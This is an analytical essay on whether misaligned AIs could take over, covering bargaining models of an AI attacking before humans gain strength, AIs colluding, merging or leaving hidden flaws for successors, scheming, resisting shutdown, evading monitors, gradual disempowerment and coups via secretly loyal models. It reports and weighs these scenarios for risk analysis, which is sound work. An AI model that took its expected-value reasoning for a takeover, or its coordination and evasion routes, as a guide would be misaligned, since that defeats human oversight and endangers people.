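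Fearon's general condition for an attack like this is δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, c_B is what war costs the declining side, and δ is how much the declining side values next year relative to this one. In the example, humanity is the rising side, and its chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.8. The left-hand side is 0.42 and the right-hand side is 0.01, so the condition holds.

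Attacking can also make sense at much worse odds. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is only 0.3 now and almost nothing next year. An attack is worth 3 − 1 = 2, while peace is worth at most 1, because humans could give it nothing after the first year. Both sides would still do better than by fighting if the AI had a permanent share between 0.2 and 0.4, but humans would have to keep giving it that share after they no longer needed to.

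In one ending of *AI 2027*, a developer shuts down Agent-4, an advanced AI that turns out to be misaligned. AI Futures Project's newer scenario describes what might happen if Agent-4 did not "go down without a fight". An AI in that position has little to lose by resisting unless its developer can offer it something and is likely to keep the promise.

Barnett first rejected the idea of a united misaligned side, arguing that many humans, groups and AIs would compete, with no clear line between aligned and misaligned camps, so no such side would have an advantage. Barnett later agreed that the early-strike problem was real but found the other arguments for a violent and sudden takeover significantly weaker. Barnett remained somewhat more optimistic than the critic, partly because existing institutions might adapt and a misaligned AI could try other strategies, such as campaigning for its rights.

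### Who would enforce the bargain

Legal rights could in principle solve the problem of trust. If courts guaranteed an AI's property even if it lost bargaining power, the AI would have less reason to attack while it was strong. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that AIs with rights might negotiate openly with humans instead of hiding their goals.

But courts need someone to enforce their decisions. A commenter asked Barnett who would hold "hard power" in a system of compromise, trade and law, since groups with weapons have often seized or heavily taxed other people's property. At first humans would hold it, and AIs would need to trust them. If AIs later controlled the police and armies, humans would have to trust the AIs.

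Another commenter imagined AIs that could own property but had no political power, and that acquired more than 95% of all capital within a few years. Human governments would be tempted to take much of it, and the AIs could foresee this and would then have a reason to act first. Giving the AIs political power might prevent this conflict, but would probably require abandoning one person, one vote. Barnett answered that institutions should be flexible enough to offer newly powerful groups a fair deal, since a group with no prospect of one may see a coup as its only option. This is partly a recommendation, as Barnett acknowledged, so the prediction depends on humans following it in time.

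Competition between powerful parties doesn't always protect weaker ones. One critic pointed out that Spain conquered much of the New World while quarrelling with England. Barnett replied that colonisation was a war between societies with separate laws and little shared history, whereas AIs would inherit human institutions. The difference is real and probably helps while AIs still depend on those institutions, but it offers less security once they can write and enforce their own laws.

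### Whether the AIs would fight one another

Some sceptics expect much less peace than Barnett does. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a slow takeover would turn into a fight among the AIs. If one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with pencils, each threatens the other's goal as much as humans do. Even a new version of the same AI is an enemy if its developer has changed its goals. An AI that spends years secretly gathering power therefore gives its rivals time to appear.

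The contributor models an AI's chance of ultimate success as its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of equally strong AIs that would then compete for control. Suppose the chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half each year. After three years, the AI's overall chance has risen to about 2.4%, so it does better to wait. If the growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls to about 0.4%, so it should attack immediately even though it will almost certainly fail. Weak AIs could therefore launch many doomed attacks, which would give people plenty of warning.

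Alliances would also be fragile. In the contributor's example, two AIs each have a 50% chance of winning if both wait. If one attacks first, its chance rises to 51% and its partner's falls to 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Attacking is better for each AI whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 20% instead of 50%. An AI might also report its rivals to gain humans' trust, or help humans stop whichever AI came closest to victory.

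But the second to tenth most powerful countries could probably defeat the most powerful if they fought together, and they usually don't try. The forecast of constant fighting also conflicts with Fearon's model. One reader suggested to the contributor that an AI that wanted red paperclips and one that wanted blue could agree to make 70% red and 30% blue, to reflect their relative power. Another answered that hidden information and broken promises are very common causes of war, so such agreements might often fail.

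AIs may be able to overcome these problems in ways that humans cannot. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that they might use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make their commitments verifiable. Verifiable commitments would make war between AIs less likely, but would also make it easier for them to divide the world among themselves and leave humans out. The structural version of the argument works only if AIs are peaceful enough not to destroy the world fighting over it, but still too divided to combine against us.

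### Barnett's estimate

Revolutions do happen, and in 2023 Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at "maybe 10%" over the next 50 years, and perhaps significantly higher in the very long run. Barnett called the 10% chance low, though many people would find it alarming.

Critics questioned the choice of 50 years because, if AIs think and act much faster than people, 50 calendar years could contain as many wars and revolutions as thousands of years of human history. Barnett replied that wars did not seem to have become more frequent as economic growth sped up. Barnett also argued that AIs might not think much faster than people, because developers often accept slower models in exchange for better answers. The evidence about wars is weak, as a critic pointed out, because past economic growth did not make anyone think ten times faster.

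Another commenter asked whether the estimate should be much higher if AI matched human abilities by 2027. Barnett later said on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that their views on AI had changed since 2023, but less than critics inferred.

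## The case that AIs would join forces against humans

Barnett's forecast depends on AIs staying divided, but AIs with different goals and rival owners might still have more in common with one another than with us. Karnofsky makes the best-known case for worrying about this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that a great many AIs of roughly human ability could defeat us if they acted together, even if no single AI were smarter than a person.

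### How many copies one developer could run

Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, because computers must repeatedly adjust its internal settings as it processes an enormous amount of text and other data. One copy of the finished model needs only a tiny fraction of that power to do a day's work. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a fortune to develop but costs a customer very little to run. Once training ends, the computers used for it can run copies of the model.

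Karnofsky estimates the number of copies using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that around 2036 a developer trains a model that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training the model takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the five billion people of working age.

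The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using the central estimate would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. One reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent nearly all its money on training. Karnofsky replied that a model this valuable would soon attract more money. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same machines.

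Another reader checked the estimate using the rule of thumb that the computing used to train a language model is enough for it to write about as much text as it learned from. By that measure, the AI population would still explode, but it would level off as developers ran out of new training text.

Amodei's millions of instances would be fewer than Karnofsky's 300 million human-speed workers, but each would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million instances at the top of that range would match Karnofsky's workforce, although Amodei notes that the physical world and slow software might hold them back.

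### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest well-documented example of AI teamwork so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved it. Roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, and OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Karnofsky's imagined workforce is about thirty thousand times larger.

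OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, about 270 per agent, or three an hour each. But humans set the goal and steered the work. OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try various approaches. When about a hundred agents solved a related problem, the researchers moved others over from unrelated work. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

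This is good evidence that thousands of agents can work together, but not that they would choose to do so against their owner's wishes. The agents all ran on successive versions of one company's model and used channels that the company had opened for them. An alliance against humans would have to include AIs belonging to several owners and form without permission.

### Why rivalry between owners might not protect us

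Karnofsky's reply about the balance of power depends on whose side the AIs take. Suppose ten companies have equally capable AIs. If one company's AI tries to seize power, the other nine companies can use theirs to stop it, but only if those nine AIs side with their owners rather than with the rebel AI.

Karnofsky expects that AIs planning a revolt would mostly behave until they had a real chance, as discontented populations usually do. Their good behaviour would encourage people to deploy more of them. The AIs would also need somewhere safe to run their servers, because humans could otherwise bomb or disconnect the main data centres. They might use payment or threats to get people to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts to communicate with one another.

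In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, argues that if one AI becomes so capable that people need several other powerful AIs to restrain it, all of them together may be strong enough to overpower humanity. He says that a group of AIs has a "coordination DSA" (decisive strategic advantage) if its members are able to act together and could take over by doing so. The structural argument relies on rival AIs to block a takeover, but those rivals could form an alliance instead.

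The AIs would still need a way to coordinate, and Carlsmith points out that they might be unable to communicate without humans watching. People could also rely less on AI agents for protection, for instance by using security software whose behaviour they can verify. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs only somewhat more capable than humans, but doubts it would work against highly superintelligent ones.

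Humans could form an alliance too. One of Karnofsky's readers argued that an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, which gives people a stronger reason to unite than in most civil wars. The reader admitted that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is far from perfect.

AIs also need a reason to side with one another. They might want the same things, strike a bargain despite wanting different things, or share an interest in escaping human control.

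### Similar values by default

An AI doesn't need a deal to help another AI that shares its goals. Carlsmith (2023) considers this possibility in *Scheming AIs*, a study of "scheming", or performing well in training in order to gain power later for oneself or other AIs. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and has had standard training on long, varied tasks.

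Suppose a model writing code for its developer could leave a hidden flaw that would let a later model escape. If the earlier model expects the later one to share its goals, it has a reason to leave the flaw even if it has no chance of escaping, because the later model would use its freedom to pursue those goals.

The earlier model has some reason to help its successor even if their goals differ, as long as the successor's goals are closer to its own than human goals are. Carlsmith expects a model's values to be much closer to its successor's than to any particular person's. He also expects them to be much closer to those of a rival company's model, if the two were trained similarly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are particularly concerned about instances of one superintelligent AI, and about an AI and its improved versions, which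 may share goals because of how they are built.

Barnett answers that several companies will train their own models and then adjust them for different uses, which should give the models a variety of goals. Carlsmith also concedes that different training might make AIs' motivations differ more than people's do. But a developer can give millions of copies the same adjustment, so a world with many different models could still contain large groups of identical copies.

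Barnett's better answer is that even identical copies may not be on the same side, because they may have indexical preferences, which refer to whoever holds them. Identical twins who each think "I want the house" have the same preference in one sense, but they can't both get the house. Training might produce such preferences in AIs. Carlsmith describes models that care only about the reward for their current task. Two instances of such a model working on different tasks would presumably care about different rewards.

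Nobody yet knows whether advanced AIs would have preferences of this kind. Researchers can measure how similarly two models behave, but that doesn't show whether copies of those models would make sacrifices for one another. Similar values seem most likely to produce an alliance among instances of one model, and less likely to produce one among models from companies that train them differently. In that case, a takeover would require a few large groups of AIs to agree with each other.

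### Bargains between AIs that want different things

AIs with different goals might cooperate against humans even if nobody programmed them to. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would be rational for two AIs to work together at humans' expense if this made it easier for each to achieve its own goals.

This also applies to AIs with limited skills. One way to make an AI safer is to train it as an expert in a single field, without the knowledge of hacking or persuasion that it would need to escape human control. But Bengio and colleagues warn that several such AIs could combine their skills if they were agents that had the goal of preserving themselves. If so, piecemeal control is less reassuring, because a group could have abilities that none of its members has.

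The allies would need to trust each other, though. Suppose the earlier model leaves the hidden flaw in return for a share of whatever power its successor gains. Once the successor has escaped, it would no longer need the earlier model and could keep all the power.

Carlsmith discusses two solutions from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has debated AI collusion with the engineer Eric Drexler. In one, an AI with the secret goal of making staples hides a promise in its code to share power with an AI whose secret goal is making paperclips. The second AI inspects the code and confirms that the promise is real. If the AIs were neural networks like today's, the first would need to be able to rewrite its own internal settings, and the second would need to be able to understand them. They would probably also have to keep humans from learning how to do the same. Carlsmith considers these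 strong assumptions for AIs that are only somewhat superhuman.

Yudkowsky's other solution relies on prediction, and could work even if the successor doesn't exist yet. It resembles a philosophical puzzle called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will give them a lift only if they will pay on reaching town. After the ride, the passenger has no selfish reason to pay. But if the driver is good at predicting people, only passengers who would pay get a ride. Similarly, an AI might help a successor only if it could predict that the successor would return the favor, and a successor that understood this might do so.

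Carlsmith takes AI coordination seriously but thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that deals between AIs will be feasible and that AIs will obviously choose to unite against humans. Humans would begin with most of the world's established power, so an AI might also do well by staying on their side. Barnett objects to the emphasis on decision theory, and thinks coordination is hard mostly because it is difficult to synchronise communication and effort without waste, which is why organisations often become less efficient as they grow.

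OpenAI's 10,000 agents are relevant to Barnett's objection because waste did not stop them from communicating enough to solve a very hard problem together. However, people helped them share ideas, and the agents didn't have to decide whom to trust or how to divide the rewards.

A commenter on a forum copy of Karnofsky's essay argued that rival owners would have no reason to let their AIs inspect one another. Each company would, however, inspect its own AIs to make sure they served it. A method that let two AIs verify each other's intentions would probably also help their owners verify those intentions. If the AIs planned by email, an investigator could read the messages, or pose as an AI and ask to join.

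This is one of the strongest replies to the idea of an AI alliance, because it means that easier trust between AIs could also make alignment easier. But this would only help if companies used the methods available to them, and another commenter expected many to put short-term profit first. The AIs might also become better at hiding their intentions than people were at detecting them. The commenter who raised the objection still worried that companies, states and AIs might together produce an economy that no longer served humans.

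### Merging into one agent

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested on a mailing list that two AIs would no longer need to trust each other if they merged, comparing them to companies that want to cooperate. Dai (2008) explains in *trade or merge?* that companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with hidden information. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and staff act in the owners' interests. Merging might suit AIs better than it suits companies, perhaps because two AIs could build a third that had no private interests of its own.

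The new agent would pursue a compromise between its founders' goals. Suppose the AIs that wanted red and blue paperclips each value every doubling of their favourite colour equally. If the merged agent makes a fraction r of its paperclips red, it could maximise 0.7 × ln(r) + 0.3 × ln(1 − r), where the weights reflect the founders' bargaining power. It would then make 70% of its paperclips red and 30% blue. But if each founder's satisfaction rose in proportion to the number of paperclips in its favourite colour, an agent maximising 0.7 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r) would make only red ones. The founder that wanted blue would have reason to refuse those terms, so the two would still have to bargain before they merged.

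Hanson has argued that if AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property, humans could live comfortably on their investments, like pensioners in a foreign country. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace. They would then have one less reason to maintain the laws that protect humans.

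Dai also points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. That might keep well-behaved AIs out of a hostile alliance, but it could also put them at a disadvantage if merging made the others more powerful.

A compromise between AIs could include humans. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 rules Earth and enforces a treaty between rivals. The treaty limits one rival, Agent-4, to 25% of the resources in space and another, Deep-2, to 50%, and leaves the rest to be distributed through human institutions. *The polarity problem* also treats a future with several powers as likely to be safer for humanity. But humans would need bargaining power to get and keep a place in such a treaty.

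Barnett noted in 2023 that AIs could not yet merge. A commenter objected that engineers routinely combine models by changing their internal settings. Barnett replied that this differed from two agents agreeing to pursue a combination of their values, and doubted that it would reliably produce an agent with those combined values. That seems right, since blending two models' skills doesn't show that they have agreed to compromise on their goals.

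Gradual progress in coordination wouldn't stop AIs from eventually acting as one agent. Barnett's point that coordination should improve gradually applies to merging too. AIs would be only modestly better at coordinating than humans when people began to hand over control, so our smarter descendants would be the ones to deal with flawless mergers. But another commenter asked how we know that our descendants would find a solution if AIs were already in control.

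### A shared interest in escaping control

AIs with unrelated goals might all try to avoid being shut down. An AI usually can't achieve its goal after someone shuts it down, so Bengio and colleagues expect self-preservation and power-seeking to emerge from almost any goal. An AI that trades shares and one that schedules lorries could therefore both benefit if humans could no longer turn them off.

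AIs might also come to care about other AIs simply because they are AIs. Carlsmith notes that people form groups based on very broad similarities, and imagines that AIs might come to see AI liberation as a moral cause. But he considers this speculative, because it requires AIs to develop one quite specific goal, and humans may be a poor guide to how AIs would behave.

AIs that share an interest in freedom might still not fight for it. Carlsmith points out that many people would benefit from having a billion dollars but don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the attempt is costly and will probably fail. An AI with modest goals might likewise prefer to keep doing its work. Each AI might also want another to risk rebelling first. One of Karnofsky's readers added that slave revolts have usually failed, and that billions of AIs would need something like a government of their own,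 which humans could disrupt.

However, a rebellion that had already begun might attract other AIs. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith suggests they might join hoping to share the spoils, or because they would be worse off if humans defeated the first rebel.

Barnett takes shared grievances seriously and thinks legal rights for AIs could remove them. Rights might satisfy an AI that resented working without pay, but an AI that objected to shutdown would be much harder to satisfy, because a right not to be shut down would take away one of people's main safeguards against a misaligned AI. Reform might also come too late, since an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has little to gain from property rights that take years to become law.

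## The case that no alliance is needed

Humans could lose control even if AIs with different owners never trust one another enough to form an alliance. One AI might become strong enough to need no partners, people might hand decisions to competing AIs until they could no longer take back control, or a few people might use obedient AIs to seize power.

### How a lead could grow

Bostrom's scenario of a takeover by the first superintelligence depends on the leader being far ahead of everyone else. Most inventors get only a modest lead from a new technology, and Hanson expects the same of AI. AI might be different mainly because it can do research, including on how to build better AI.

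*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, as of early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would let the number of AI workers grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Suppose AIs and humans each contribute one unit of research this year. Next year the AIs would contribute 25 units and the humans 1.04, so the total would be about thirteen times larger.

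Thirteen times the effort would probably produce much less than thirteen times the progress, because researchers need computers to test their ideas and the extra AIs would have to share them. The calculation also covers all the world's AIs together, so it gives a reason to expect fast progress but not to expect one developer to get far ahead of the others.

A lead could still grow. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, each making one month's progress per month, until the leader's AI becomes good enough to double the speed of the leader's research. Three months later, the leader has made another six months' progress, and the follower has just reached the point where its own research doubles in speed. The follower is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap between their systems has doubled. If research ran at ten times its old speed, a three-month lag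 would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

The lag might also grow. A follower that keeps up by studying the leader's products and published methods will fall further behind if the leader stops releasing them. But a leader that runs out of easy improvements will slow down, and the follower can catch up.

### How large the leads are now

The easiest lead to measure is that of closed models over open-weight ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the internal settings that training produced, while customers can use a closed model only through its developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days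 earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several of the best-known open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

Other measures give broadly similar results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, which it says is about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But open-weight models may look better on public tests than they really are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

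The gap may be slightly wider in cybersecurity, which would be especially useful for a takeover, but it has been shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

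These figures are evidence against one model being far ahead of the rest. Anyone with enough computers can run a model about as good as the best public one from early September, and rival companies' closed models may be even closer to the current best. If the best public model tried to seize power tomorrow, its opponents would have systems nearly as capable.

But Raschka compares only publicly available models, and points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A small lead could also matter more in cybersecurity than elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. An attacker could exploit a delay of days without being years ahead, although the ability to break into browsers falls far short of the ability to take over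 the world.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Two leading companies have produced quite different evidence about this. Google DeepMind's October safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

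Both statements could be true. Code changes with around 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% of the total in April to 91% in September, yet people still had to guide or contribute to most changes repeatedly. If writing code was never the slowest part of the work, AI could write most of the code and still speed up the lab only a little. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to gains made after the report. Still, the report is better evidence, because it assessed the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a successful run of product launches.

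Evidence from Anthropic, however, suggests that AI is speeding up AI development. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

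If Anthropic and DeepMind had been progressing at the same speed, and Anthropic then sustained double that speed while DeepMind's stayed the same, Anthropic would gain a year's worth of old progress on DeepMind every year and would soon have a very large lead. But the size of Anthropic's speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

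Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence they would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

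Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) draws on the same assessment and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of data is a weak basis for that forecast, as Mowshowitz acknowledges by calling it naive. But he rightly points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept to its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A developer could therefore be pulling ahead for some time before public comparisons showed it.

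On present evidence, a lead of about three months at double speed would equal six months of progress at the old rate. That could be worth a great deal of money, but it is hard to see how it would let one AI overpower all the others and the world's governments. To take over alone, an AI would need either a much larger speed-up or a secret lead much longer than the public one.

### How easy a takeover would have to be

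Even an AI with a very large lead would need a reason to take over. In Carlsmith's framework for when an AI would rationally try to do so, the AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to help. For example, an AI that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from taking over the world unless it could do so within that time.

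It must also prefer the attempt to its other options. Let p be its chance of success, S the value it places on succeeding, F the value it places on failing, and B the value of the best it could get by behaving well. Leaving aside any scruples about the methods, it should attempt a takeover if

pS + (1 − p)F > B.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If good behaviour would get it 60, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure is worth −100 instead, the chance must be above 80%. If failure is worth 0 but the AI is almost content, with good behaviour worth 99.9, the chance must be above 99.9%.

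Carlsmith argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily, in many different ways. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it really has made one. Even that tiny benefit is enough to justify a takeover that is certain to succeed and has no downside, but the plan looks absurd if there is a 5% chance that humans will defeat the AI and shut it down.

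The number of ways an AI could win also matters. Developers might train an AI to be strongly averse to lying and hacking. An AI with many ways to win could look for one that its training did not cover. But if it could win only by lying to people or hacking data centres, even fairly crude training against those things might be enough to stop it.

Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that weaker AIs are only a stage, and that sooner or later developers will build one that could take over easily. But he thinks the earlier stage matters as well, because AIs that cannot easily take over could do a lot of useful work on alignment and security before the more dangerous ones arrive. He is also more optimistic about preventing one AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage alone than about preventing a group of AIs with different values from gaining one together, which is the scenario sceptics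 dismiss.

If one AI did gain such a lead, it could defeat the rest even if all four premises of the original argument were true. So an AI takeover isn't necessarily unlikely just because a coordinated one is, though this single-leader objection depends on a lead that nobody has yet shown.

### Losing control without a plot

Christiano doubted in 2014 that AI would make the sudden gains that Bostrom feared. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how things could go wrong without them. It starts from the fact that it is easier to train a machine to improve something we can measure than something we can't. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. An AI in charge of reducing crime might therefore lower the reported number partly by discouraging people from reporting crimes.

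People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures, as they do now. Christiano worries that society would eventually become too complicated for people to correct in this way. His scenario doesn't require any AI to have a plan to rule anything. Companies would use AI to increase profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own more and more on paper while their AI advisers misled them about how their money was being used. A country that slowed down to regain control would fall behind its rivals.

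AI's recent progress partly supports the starting point of Christiano's story. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Kapoor and colleagues see AI improving faster where a computer can easily check the result. But people have long lived with bad measures. Schools teach to the test and managers chase quarterly targets, yet parents and shareholders still have ways to object. For Christiano's story to end in a permanent loss of control, AI would also have to weaken those ways of objecting.

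*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If enough of them refuse to cooperate, the institution has to change. AI that could replace people in all these roles would remove that pressure, even if nobody intended to harm anyone.

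Each step could look sensible. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI businesses and less from wages, so it has less reason to care what workers think. The businesses use their wealth to influence the law, and AI-written news and entertainment make the new arrangement seem normal. Citizens might struggle to use the state to restrain the economy, because the state would be changing for the same reasons. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that is funded by oil revenue and can neglect its people.

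Norway, however, became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in large part because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived. Countries with elections, courts and a free press might likewise keep them if AI took over most of the work. But Norway's government still relied on Norwegian police, soldiers and civil servants, and a state that ran on AI would not need even those.

A more direct objection is that people would have AI advisers too. If those advisers were honest and capable, they could warn their owners about gradual disempowerment and help them organise against it. This makes disempowerment less likely if alignment goes well, but doesn't rule it out, because competition is part of the problem. An honest adviser might tell a chief executive that handing over control is bad for humanity, but that refusing will bankrupt the firm. Competing firms would need an agreement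 that bound all of them, and so would rival countries.

Slow adoption gives people more time to make such agreements. Organisations have handed over little authority so far. A hospital that regrets relying on AI can still hire people to do the work, but that gets harder once nobody has done it for twenty years.

Some people don't think a peaceful transfer of power to AIs would be a disaster. One reply to Carlsmith's framework was that AIs that lawfully outcompeted humans and gradually acquired most of the wealth would be much better than violent conquerors, and not very bad in themselves. Another point in the reply was that most people think it was good that humans came to dominate the Earth, and that we could see ourselves as part of a wider group that includes intelligent machines. This disagreement is about values, so someone who accepts the reply can still agree with Kulveit and colleagues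 about what is likely to happen.

Whether this process counts as an AI takeover depends on the phrase "against the will of humans". People would have agreed to each step, but they might never have agreed to the result, and by the time they objected they might be unable to reverse it. AI systems would then control the world's main decisions and resources against people's will, even though no system had seized them. In that case, gradual disempowerment would refute premise 2, that ruling the world requires unified control. If people remained content, or could still take back control, it would be a different problem from the one the sceptic was discussing. Neither case would show that a coordinated takeover is likely.

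The second half of Christiano's essay describes something closer to an ordinary takeover. Some AIs might learn to seek influence because doing so helped them score well in training, and behave well as long as that helped them gain influence. A war or a large cyberattack could then cause a few of them to stop doing their jobs. The disruption would give others an opportunity to do the same, until people could no longer repair the damage. The AIs would only have to respond to the same crisis in similar ways, without agreeing on anything beforehand. Similar responses are more likely if their choices are not independent.

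### A few people with obedient AI

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power. The coup collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. People who want to seize a country have always needed many others to carry out their orders, and those others can refuse.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this safeguard. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. If those systems were good enough, the leader could ignore the courts and the legislature without fearing a mutiny.

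Someone inside an AI company could also give its models a secret loyalty. The models would work normally for their customers and pass their tests, while waiting to help the person who had corrupted them. If AIs were doing most of the company's research, they could pass the same loyalty on to the next generation of models. If an army later bought robots or planning software from the company, those systems might help that person carry out a coup.

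Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about a small group having exclusive access to AI that is very good at military strategy, hacking or weapons research. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models than they release and use their AIs with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. Because of this gap between private and public systems, a company's leaders could have an advantage over the rest of the country even if rival companies were only a month or two behind.

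Those rivals are the most obvious obstacle to this plan. A government or company that saw a coup coming could use its own AIs to resist, as in the structural version of the sceptic's argument. Armies are also likely to test AI for years before trusting it with weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose further defences, such as outside audits that look for secret loyalties, models that refuse to help with coups, and rules that give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. But an audit would need to be very good, because a disloyal model would try to pass it.

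This kind of coup would not be an AI takeover, because humans would still rule, even if only a few of them. It also requires AIs that reliably obey someone, whereas the usual technical worry is that they won't obey anyone.

But secret loyalties weaken premise 3. Suppose that a bank, a power company and an army use models from the same developer, and that someone has made all of those models secretly loyal to one person. The systems would have separate owners and unrelated jobs, and might never have exchanged a message, but they could all act for that person on the same day. If that person then lost control of them, the human coup could become an AI takeover.

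## Whether a secret alliance of AIs could hold together

AIs that wanted to seize power together would have to hide the plan from the people who could still switch them off, and any of them could betray the rest. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that such plots would be fragile and easy to prevent. He argues that collusion depends on circumstances, and that people choose the circumstances in which AI systems work. He was responding to a common view that if people used several question-answering systems, each far more capable than a person, to check one another's answers, the systems would conspire to deceive them.

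The report listed conditions that make collusion easier and others that make it harder. Drexler added the condition about communication when he restated the argument online in 2022.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | few systems have to take part | many have to take part |
| Defectors | the plot survives a few defections | one defection ruins it |
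| Similarity | the systems share histories and objectives | their histories differ and their objectives clash |
| Communication | any two systems can exchange information | information flows only through narrow channels |
| Repetition | they deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | each makes a single choice, mostly unseen |
| Shared knowledge | they all know that these conditions hold | they lack much of the knowledge a plot would need |

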